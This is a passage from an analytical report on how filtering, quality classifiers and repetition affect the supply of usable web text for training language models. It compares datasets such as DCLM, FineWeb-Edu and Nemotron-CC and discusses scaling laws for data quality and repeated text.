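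| DCLM-Baseline as released | The whole pool of 240 trillion tokens | 1.6% | 3.8 ÷ 240 trillion |
| FineWeb's three own rules | One English crawl after earlier rules and duplicate removal | about 78% | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2 | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | 36% | 5.4 ÷ 15 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 3 | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | 9% | 1.3 ÷ 15 trillion |

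The two rules in the sample look severe partly because the sample includes every language. English makes up 28.2% of it, but 50.4% passes the stop-word rule. So at least a fifth of the sample must be text that the English filter would reject but that contains a couple of the listed words, perhaps in a menu or a copyright notice. The rates also can't be multiplied together, because the rules remove many of the same pages. Keeping 45.3%, then 50.4%, then 28.2% would leave 6.4%, but the full RefinedWeb recipe leaves 13% even with additional rules.

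Retention rates for DCLM-Baseline, the main training set from the DataComp-LM project, range from about 1% to 2.1%. Mohri and colleagues measured 2.1% on their sample, but in their introduction they describe the dataset as about 1% of Common Crawl. The 1% looks like loose rounding, because they apply it to the full 3.8 trillion tokens, which are 1.6% of the 240-trillion-token pool. The gap between 1.6% and 2.1% probably comes from duplicates. The sample is about one part in 360,000 of the pool, so a page and its copy are rarely both in it, and deduplication removes little.

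The classifier's effect is harder to work out from these figures. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tenth of documents, and a tenth of the 13% left by the rules would be 1.3% of the pool, even before duplicates were removed. The released dataset is a larger share of the pool than that, which suggests that high-scoring documents are longer than average.

Li and colleagues chose to keep a tenth of the documents. They ranked the documents and cut at that fixed share, so the classifier would have discarded nine tenths even if the web were much better. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that reach a fixed score, so its share would rise if the pages improved. But its developers chose the score by testing models, and they took into account how much text those tests needed, so neither rate measures how much good text exists.

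### What strict filtering bought

The DCLM team had good reason to filter strictly. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained with 6.6 times as much compute. The DCLM model scored 6.6 points higher than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with openly available training data, and took 40% less compute to train. It also nearly tied with Llama 3 on the project's wider set of tasks.

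Villalobos and colleagues expected less from selecting data, relying on the pruning study by Marion and colleagues, which found a gain of only about 1%. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Marion and colleagues tested how well a model predicted other web text, while MMLU consists of exam questions, and the DCLM classifier favours text that resembles explanations and answers. The gap in compute also exaggerates the benefit of filtering, because Llama 3 8B differs from the DCLM model in many ways besides its web text, and a model that small gains little from each additional trillion tokens.

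How much filtering helps therefore depends heavily on the test. In the experiments by Penedo and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the model trained on Matrix, the next best dataset, needed about 300 billion. Judged by MMLU alone, filtering was equivalent to having nearly eight times as much text, which would make up for most of what the filter discards. The 2024 forecast does not account for this gain. It subtracts discarded text from the supply but projects demand from past growth in dataset sizes, regardless of quality.

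### NVIDIA's five quality levels

Su and colleagues objected to strict filters because they leave too little unique text for the largest training runs. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the unique text in DCLM about fifteen times, or that in FineWeb-Edu about seventy-five times. For Nemotron-CC, they tried to find more good text by combining three classifiers. Two predict how two different large models would rate a text's educational value, and the third is the DCLM classifier.

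Each classifier ranks every page and divides the ranking into twenty equal bands, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three bands. If the canal diary is in band 8 for both educational classifiers and band 16 for the DCLM classifier, it gets 16. Under this rule, the top band would hold 5% of pages if the three rankings were identical and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if they were unrelated. In the finished dataset it holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers don't agree much about which pages are best.

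For each band, the team took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, with 34% of the text from that band. They then used the benchmark scores to group the bands into five levels.

| Level | Bands | Tokens (billion) | Share of the dataset's real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
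| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 402 | 9.2% |

Band 19 was far better than any other, but bands 12 to 18 differed only marginally, so a threshold within that range would separate text of about the same value.

In a separate test on 13 crawls, the combined method labelled 25% of the text high-quality, compared with 8% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 11% for the DCLM classifier. The combined method left out the FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, both in this test and in its final version. Models trained on the three selections averaged 59.4, 59.0 and 58.4 respectively on nine benchmarks. The DCLM model trailed only because it scored about as well as guessing on one test of social reasoning. Without that test, it would lead the combined method's model by 0.4 points. The combined method therefore did about as well as the two stricter filters while keeping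 more than twice as much text as either.

Su and colleagues also stopped applying hand-written rules to pages with high scores, because the rules had been removing good text. The model scored 57.5 on MMLU when the rules were applied only to low-scoring pages, compared with 54.1 when they were applied to all pages and 55.5 when they were not used. The average of the other tests hardly changed, so the MMLU gain is encouraging but may be partly due to chance.

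After training on a trillion tokens, a model using the full dataset, including its synthetic text, scored 53.0 on MMLU and averaged 57.8 over ten benchmarks. A model using DCLM scored 53.4 on MMLU and averaged 57.0. Using a smaller selection of 1.1 trillion tokens from the full dataset raised the scores to 59.0 and 60.1, but nearly half of that selection was synthetic questions and answers, so the gain can't be attributed to better filtering alone.

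For the longer run that had prompted the work, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. They used the top three quality levels for the first 9 trillion tokens and only the highest for the rest, leaving out the bottom two levels they had labelled. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their average scores were much closer, at 64.7 and 64.2.

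NVIDIA used the same cutoff a year later. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) reports that the English web portion of the model's training data came only from the medium, medium-high and high quality levels.

Some poor text still scores well enough to be kept. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the developers translated pages from nine other languages into English and found that some adverts and everyday conversations among them had scored highly. A further check by a language model removed about 10.6% of those tokens, and benchmark scores improved slightly.

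### Keeping more text by cleaning it

Most rules accept or reject a whole page. The FLUX pipeline, which Gowtham and colleagues published in 2026, deletes bad lines and keeps the rest where it can. If the 900-word lock article included a twenty-word cookie notice, FLUX would cut only the notice. But if the deleted lines hold more than 5% of a page's tokens, FLUX discards the whole page.

Gowtham and colleagues compared four versions of their filters on the same files. For each version, they trained a model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens and averaged its scores on nine benchmarks.

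| Filters | Tokens left after duplicate removal (billion) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 | 41.76 |
| Standard rules for whole pages added | 23.4 | 44.24 |
| More page rules and some line cleaning added | 21.0 | 44.68 |
| FLUX | 27.2 | 45.45 |

FLUX kept 16% more text than the standard page rules and scored 1.2 points higher. Part of the extra text came from dropping a rule that rejected any page with a word from a list of offensive terms.

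FLUX then applies two classifiers and keeps a page if either accepts it. One is the DCLM classifier with a stricter cut-off than the original, and the other selects pages that resemble benchmark questions. At the chosen cut-offs, they keep about 27% of the text that reaches them. FLUX produced 50 billion tokens from one crawl in late 2025, and the DCLM pipeline produced 40 billion from the same crawl. Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 51.9 when trained on 60 billion tokens from FLUX and 50.5 when trained on the same number from the DCLM pipeline.

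The second classifier makes that comparison less impressive than it looks. Gowtham and colleagues trained it on pages similar to practice questions from the same nine benchmarks they used for the evaluation, which gave FLUX an advantage on those tests. They also ran each comparison only once. Without the classifiers, FLUX still yielded 13% more text than FineWeb from the same crawl, but its lead in average score was only half a point. There is fairly good evidence that better cleaning can keep more text without harming the model, but only weak evidence that FLUX text is better than DCLM text.

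### Discarded text and useless text

A filter compares pages with one another. When a developer needs 1 trillion tokens and has 15 trillion to choose from, it makes sense to drop a page the model could learn from because a better one is available. The same page may be worth keeping for a run that needs all 15 trillion. A retention rate of 9% therefore reflects how selective the developer could be, and the discarded 91% includes a great deal of useful training text.

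Classifiers can disagree widely about which pages are high-quality. On one crawl from 2021, Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers together selected 11.4 million pages as high-quality, but only 10% of those pages were selected by both. Each classifier rejected most of the other's choices, yet both selections produced good models. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and Reddit posts than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, so the pages that the educational filter removed were evidently of some use in training.

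Some discarded text is probably close to useless, such as garbled pages or the hose listing. But the retention rates don't distinguish such text from the canal diary. The diary scores a 2 for educational value, so FineWeb-Edu excludes it, but NVIDIA puts it in its medium level and trains on it.

In their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable. FineWeb had about 20 trillion tokens after duplicates were removed within each crawl, and FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion, or less than 7%. NVIDIA's top three quality levels hold 70% of the real text in Nemotron-CC. On the 13 test crawls, applying rules only to low-scoring pages left about 78% of the deduplicated English text, so NVIDIA trains on roughly 55% of it. FineWeb-Edu's share is below the forecast's range and NVIDIA's is above it. Both developers chose their thresholds by testing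 which text trained the better model.

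## What a quality score measures

Developers call the scores from both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers "quality" scores, but the two classifiers were trained on different examples and measure different things.

### Four meanings of quality

In its oldest sense, a quality score measures how closely text resembles a reference set, a collection that developers take as their model of good text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a classifier trained to distinguish raw Common Crawl text from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The DCLM classifier works the same way, but its reference set consists of explanations and answers to instructions.

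Quality can also mean a language model's rating of a page's educational value, as in FineWeb-Edu, or the effect that text has on a model trained on it, as Villalobos and colleagues defined it in 2024. The fourth meaning is ease of learning. In this sense, text is good if a model learns from it so efficiently that the model also gets better at predicting messier text.

A page can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A diary of a canal holiday, for example, has little educational value, but its chatty asides about how locks work might closely resemble explanations on Reddit, and it might contain facts about the canal that appear nowhere else.

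Developers care most about the effect on the trained model, but they can't train a new model to test each page. Instead, they use a score of one of the first two kinds that takes little compute, then check it by training models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each candidate classifier sorted the same English web text into tiers. The Beam developers repeated the better tiers more often, using the same schedule for every classifier, and trained a series of models on each version of the text.

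### How a page gets a high score

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier of the resemblance kind is really ranking. Suppose its developers train it on equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary web pages. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of document x in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the general web. An ideal classifier then gives the document the score

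score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r / (r + 1), where r = p_ref(x) / p_web(x).

The score depends only on the ratio r, so a page scores highly if pages like it are much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if they are rare in both. In this invented example, the reference set consists of explanations and answers.

| Kind of page | Per million reference documents | Per million web pages | Ratio r | Score |
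|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on choosing a phone | 800 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Explanation of a canal lock | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

Phone advice is forty times as common as explanations of locks in the reference set, but it ranks lower because it is also very common on the web.

The pages that pass the threshold don't have the same mixture as the reference set either, because the filter keeps them in the proportions in which they occur on the web. If two kinds of page are equally common in the reference set and have ratios of 2 and 8, a filter that keeps both will keep four times as much of the first kind as of the second.

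### Better benchmark scores, less resemblance

To test how this affects a model, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (a million documents chosen for their factual content) and the questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. For each set, they trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top fractions of the ranking, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any.

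Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest selection lowered accuracy, probably because the text had become too specialised.

With every reference set except ARC-Easy, mild filtering lowered the models' loss on the reference set, and strict filtering raised it again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. If the filter worked by making the training text more like the reference set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set.

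The U-shape arises because the classifier also ranks documents within the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten bands by score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top band and rose sharply on the bottom one, whose documents look most like ordinary web pages. Averaging the loss across all ten bands gives the U-shape. The top band was also closer in content to ARC-Easy. Further training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that band alone improved its ARC-Easy score, but training it on the same amount of text from all of KnowledgePile did not.

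Importance sampling picks web pages so that the selection has the same mixture as the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering did, but worse benchmark results. So classifier filtering worked partly because it failed to imitate the reference set.

The paper claims that filtered text can beat the reference set itself, even when there is plenty of reference text to train on, but its experiment supports a narrower conclusion. OpenOrca, the hand-picked collection that the process started from, is too small to train on, so the team used it to select the top 20% of the web collection and called that selection the new reference set. They then trained a second classifier on the new set and kept the top 1% of its ranking. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, and the model trained on the 20% scored 50.1%. A strict second round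 of filtering therefore beat a looser first round, but the experiment doesn't show that web pages beat OpenOrca.

### Does clean text help with dirty text?

Nait Saada and colleagues proposed another way to define quality, which doesn't depend on a reference set or a benchmark. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text,

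where both models train on the same amount of text. With a perfect training procedure and enough text, the best way to learn to predict dirty text would be to train on dirty text. If clean text does better, it must be because the model learns more easily from it.

They first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. Models trained on text with less shuffling mostly did better, even when tested on text with more shuffling. The main exception was the model trained on no shuffled text, presumably because it had never learned what shuffled text looks like. Curves fitted to results from models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggested that the pattern changes little with model size, so a developer could run the test on small models with less compute.

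Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to sort web pages by their resemblance to OpenOrca. Training on higher-scoring pages did not reliably help models predict lower-scoring ones. Models trained on some of the middle bands even predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

This is a demanding test for a score that partly reflects subject matter. A model trained only on clear explanations of chemistry will predict holiday diaries poorly, however clean the chemistry text is. So high-scoring pages may still be good, but the failure shows that the score, unlike the share of shuffled documents, isn't a general measure of cleanliness.

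### Educational content or encyclopaedic style

Some classifiers are trained on ratings of educational value, with instructions that tell the rating model what to look for. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether such classifiers respond to content or to presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the format. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers behind Nemotron-CC.

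| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, first educational classifier | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, second educational classifier | 1.18 | 1.59 |

At the FineWeb-Edu classifier's usual threshold of 3, rewriting moved about 6% of pages from rejected to accepted (the paper's abstract rounds this to 7%). That is a large change for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked, from science to literature.

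The ratings that the classifiers learned from may be partly at fault. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb's developers had given to a language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages where rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

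The experiment shows that style affects the score, but it doesn't show that this is a flaw in the score. A model may learn more easily from a rewritten page if the rewriting put a muddled explanation in order. Settling that would require training models on both versions, and the study compares only scores. This complicates forecasting because the same information can count as usable or unusable text depending on its layout.

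### Earlier warnings

Researchers had raised similar doubts about the GPT-3 filter. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested whether stricter filtering always helps. He trained a similar classifier to recognise pages that Reddit users had voted for, and used it to make six training sets from Common Crawl. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%, but every set held 40 gigabytes, so the amount of text could not affect the comparison. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

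Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao explained the fall by Goodhart's law: a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimize hard for it. A page can score well because it shares surface features with the reference set, and a very strict filter selects for those features. As a check, he measured how much of each training set resembled books or medical abstracts. Strict filtering made both kinds of text scarcer, although neither is junk, and the losses began before accuracy fell on the tasks most similar to those texts.

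OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of the text, more than any of Gao's filters did. But Gao didn't expect his turning points to apply to other classifiers, and later classifiers with better reference sets have worked well at strict settings.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep. They rebuilt the filter from its published description and scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher scores. A one-point increase in score, in percentage points, was associated with a doubling of local home values, 17 points more college graduates among adults, or 14 points more of the population living in urban areas. By these estimates, an area with homes worth four times as much, 34 points more graduates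 and 70 points more urban residents would score about 9 points higher. All the factors the researchers measured together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion articles, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, which would hurt the canal diary's score.

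The scores also had little to do with how people usually judge writing. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about the same as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prizewinning novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

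Length is another example of an accidental preference. In the GPT-3 replica, doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points. In the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, the classifier based on OpenOrca gave higher scores to short documents, because OpenOrca's documents are short. The two filters would rank a long page and a short one differently for reasons unrelated to their quality.

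### Why developers use classifiers anyway

Filtering with classifiers works, at least as measured by benchmarks. When Li and colleagues compared several ways of filtering for quality in the DataComp-LM project, a simple word-based classifier gave the best results. Keeping its top 10% of documents worked better than keeping the top 15% or 20%. Nait Saada and colleagues, who doubt what the score means, also found that filtering by it raised accuracy. A score that responds to length, layout and subject can still be useful if filtering by it also removes enough bad text.

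A defender could add that people use language models largely to get questions answered, so there is a reason to favor text that resembles explanations and answers. Text that prepares a model for a science quiz may also prepare it for that use.

But some of the gain may come from exam questions that are already on the web. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports an experiment in which the developers mixed 35 test questions, with their answers, into 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages. They ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any such question in the original crawl would become about twenty times as common in the training text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently.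 The team's own classifier, trained on ratings of clarity, accuracy, grammar and general usefulness, gave the questions little advantage.

The Gaperon models, which were trained on text from that more general classifier, did poorly on benchmarks. The version with 8 billion parameters answered 52% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 63% for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose training data had passed through the DCLM classifier. But a separate language model, used as a judge, rated the Gaperon model's continuations of recent scientific abstracts above OLMo 2's. The developers acknowledge that other training choices may have lowered the benchmark scores, so the 11-point gap can't be attributed to the filter alone. The results still suggest that a filter can improve a model's writing while lowering its exam scores, or the reverse.

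### Quality as a number in a scaling law

All these filters eventually sort pages into kept and discarded. Another approach is to treat quality as a quantity that trades off against the amount of text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for loss:

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the text, which ranges from just above 0 to 1 (clean text). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When Q is 1, the formula is the ordinary one. As Q falls, the middle term grows, as it would with less text.

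To get an exchange rate, hold the model size and the loss fixed. D^β × Q^γ must then stay the same, so the number of tokens needed at quality Q is

D(Q) = D(1) × (1/Q)^(γ/β).

For ordinary language modelling, Subramanyam and colleagues estimated β at 0.396 and γ at 0.401, so the exponent γ/β is about 1.01. At a quality of 0.5, a developer should therefore need 2^(γ/β), or about 2.02, times as many tokens to reach the same loss as with clean text.

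"Half-quality" text here means web text in which half the samples were damaged. The team damaged a sample by replacing half its tokens with random ones, and Q is the share of samples they left intact. Needing twice as much text when half the samples are damaged means that the damaged ones were worth almost nothing but did little harm beyond taking up room. For translation between English and German, where the team blanked out tokens instead of replacing them, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.6, so the model was still learning something from the damaged samples.

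The exponent for the effective amount of text is γ/β, which is almost exactly 1 for language modelling. Subramanyam and colleagues instead look at γ, which describes how the loss changes, and interpret a value well below 1 as a sign that models cope better with damaged text than theory predicts.

Real web pages differ in subtler ways than this. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar exchange rate for 3.7 trillion tokens of English web text with near-copies removed. They ranked the documents by the average of two classifier scores and divided them into six bands. They then trained 27 models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on different mixtures and looked for the band weights that best explained the results. They assumed that a token's value falls by the same factor from each band to the next, and the best fit for that factor was e^(−0.922), or about 0.40.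 Ignoring repetition, it therefore takes about two and a half tokens from one band to replace one from the band above. The fitted law then predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

Those losses came from five sets of test questions, including MMLU and ARC, so the exchange rate measures how much a token helps a model answer questions. A law fitted to how well models predict diaries or novels could rank the bands quite differently.

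### Counting text with a cut-off

An estimate of the stock of usable text that relies on a quality cut-off depends first on the choice of score. Su and colleagues compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same crawl. Counting every page that either classifier chose would give 1.5 times as many pages as using the DCLM classifier alone, and 2.2 times as many as using the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone. Some developers no longer rely on a single score. Li and colleagues, the CuraWeb team, rate each page on nine measures because one overall score can hide a defect in an otherwise good page.

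A cut-off also ignores differences among the pages it keeps, and the weights from Liu and colleagues show how much this distorts the count. The table omits the lowest fifth of the text, which they did not train on.

| Position in the ranking | Share of all text | Value of a token | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 31% |
| 5% to 20% | 15% | 0.40 | 38% |
| 20% to 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 20% |
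| 40% to 60% | 20% | 0.06 | 8% |
| 60% to 80% | 20% | 0.03 | 3% |

Villalobos and colleagues put the usable share at 10% to 40%. On these weights, if tokens within a band are equally valuable, the top 10% of this collection holds 44% of the total value and the top 40% holds 89%. Moving the cut-off from 10% to 40% therefore makes the stock four times as large but only about twice as valuable. The comparison is only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues started from text already cleaned by a process modelled on RefinedWeb's.

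## Repeating the best text or admitting worse text

The weights Liu and colleagues gave their quality bands do not account for repetition, which matters once good text runs short. Suppose a developer wants to train on 10 trillion tokens and only 1 trillion reach the quality threshold. The developer can make ten passes over that trillion, so that the model trains on the lock article ten times. Alternatively, the developer can lower the threshold until 10 trillion unique tokens qualify and use each once, so that the model trains on the article once, along with the canal diary and much else that the stricter filter rejects. The developer can also compromise, for example by making four passes over the best 2.5 trillion.

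With a fixed token budget, the number of passes over the data is the budget divided by the number of unique tokens above the threshold, so choosing a threshold also sets how many times the text is repeated. Whether it is better to repeat the best text or admit worse text depends on how quickly repeated text loses its value and how much worse the extra text is.

### What a repeated token is worth

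The 2024 forecast based its estimate of the gain from repetition on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

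To turn such results into a law, they assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation,

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave a value of 15.4 for the constant R\*, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. D′ never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), or 16.4 times the unique text, however many passes a developer makes.

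For four passes over 1 trillion tokens, R is 3 and D′ is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) trillion tokens, or about 3.7 trillion. The table gives other cases.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.8 trillion | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.6 trillion | 0.64 | 0.39 |
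| 40 | 15.2 trillion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The third column also gives the break-even point for lowering the threshold. In the ten-trillion-token example, using 9 trillion worse tokens once each is better than repeating the best text only if the worse tokens are worth more than 0.76 of a top-quality token on average. With a budget of 40 trillion tokens, the worse tokens only need to be worth more than 0.36 on average.

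A developer can also mix the two, in which case the last column matters. If fresh text from the next band down is worth 0.40 of the best text, as Liu and colleagues estimated, it becomes a better use of compute than repeating the best text at about the sixteenth pass. This estimate is rough because their weights came from loss on test questions, while the repetition law came from loss on web text.

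The estimate of 15.4 for the constant is also uncertain. The full law has a second part, in which parameters lose value when a model is too large for its supply of text. Without that part, the same runs gave a constant of 2.9, and the fit was only slightly worse. The forecast's starting range of 3 to 15 for the maximum gain may well come from these two fits.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the formula to new runs and got a constant of 7.8 with the usual weight decay and 14.0 with ten times as much. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. This limits overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. With a constant of 7.8, ten passes over a trillion tokens are worth 6.3 trillion.

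### When repetition does harm

In the 2023 formula, repeated text can become worthless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out of the fit the runs they could identify in which too much repetition had made the loss rise. Lovelace and colleagues kept such runs. They counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then added a penalty to the predicted loss:

penalty = P × R × N / U,

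where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant, about 0.023 with ordinary weight decay. This version explained 95% of the variation among their repeated runs, compared with 58% for the older formula.

The penalty for repeating text depends heavily on the size of the model. On their fitted curve, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion fresh tokens lowers the loss by 0.023. Making ten passes over 1 trillion tokens instead adds a penalty of 0.0015 for a model with 7 billion parameters, which leaves nearly all of that improvement. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the penalty is 0.021, which cancels about 90% of it. These figures are extrapolated from models of at most 1 billion parameters, so their exact values deserve little trust, but they show that a number of passes that suits one model could be useless for another.

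Raising weight decay tenfold cut P by about 70%. It also raised the loss for models trained on only one pass through the text, so it is worth doing only when the text is repeated many times.

Stricter filtering gave Lovelace and colleagues better text, but that text lost its value under repetition at about the same rate. When they repeated the experiment with the more strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu, they got a P of 0.0218, against 0.0231 for FineWeb.

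Lovelace and colleagues also disagree with the 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues about how to use extra compute when text is scarce. The 2023 study advised putting more of it into passes than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to a baseline curve taken from another team's runs, and found that the advice reversed when they refitted the curve to the study's own single-pass runs. They then used each scaling law to set the model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained both models. The model based on the older law, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model based on their own law, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, reached 17.7.

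Chai and Xiong made the most direct measurements in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (autumn 2026). They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text, and read the value of repetition off the measured curves instead of inferring it from a fitted law. A token in its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that drop would take about 25 passes.

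In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, improvement on a fixed supply of text stops after about the same number of passes, however the developer divides extra compute between parameters and repetition. This limits the gain from repetition. If each repeat counts as half a pass over new text, five passes amount to three times the unique text and ten passes to 5.5 times. The forecast's range of 2 to 5 times therefore looks about right, although Villalobos and colleagues chose the upper end for a different reason.

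### Which datasets gained from filtering

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared filtering with keeping everything, using C4, which is fairly clean, and OSCAR, which is noisier. They trained each model on a fixed number of tokens: 55 billion for models with 2.8 billion parameters and 84 billion for models with 4.2 billion. If a filter left too little text, they repeated it to reach that number.

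The first filter kept the quarter of documents with the lowest perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia introductions. The second removed any document that shared a passage of at least 100 characters with another. The third, from an earlier collection called ROOTS, combined rules about length, repetition and vocabulary with a perplexity limit. The scores are averages over 19 language tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores about zero.

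| Dataset and parameters | Unfiltered | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Overlapping documents removed | ROOTS filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 21.0 | 19.1 | not tested |
| C4, 4.2 billion | 22.2 | 25.3 | 20.5 | not tested |
| OSCAR, 2.8 billion | 19.4 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| OSCAR, 4.2 billion | 21.4 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 22.0 |

With OSCAR, the perplexity filter and the removal of overlapping documents each improved results at both model sizes, but the ROOTS filter did not clearly help. With C4, only the perplexity filter helped, and only for the larger model. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that developers who are short of text should filter only noisy datasets.

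The table only partly supports that advice, because its largest gain, 3.1 points, is on the cleaner dataset. The evidence that removing overlaps harmed C4 is also weak. Nearly all of the drop comes from two of the 19 tasks, and each filtered score comes from a single run, while each unfiltered score is an average of five runs.

The smaller OSCAR model is the most relevant case for a developer deciding whether to repeat text. Removing overlaps left only 9 billion tokens, so the model trained on them about six times. It still beat a model trained once on 55 billion unfiltered tokens.

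### Quality bands that wear out

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that a developer with more compute should accept worse data. Their evidence comes from models that learn to match images with captions, not from language models. They varied how strictly they filtered a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs and how long they trained the models.

One filter, taken from the public LAION dataset, kept the tenth of image-caption pairs whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the filtered-data model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, while the other had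 gone through its pool between three and four times.

Goyal and colleagues explain this with two numbers for each quality band. The first is its starting value. A model's error after n fresh samples is

error = a × n^b + d,

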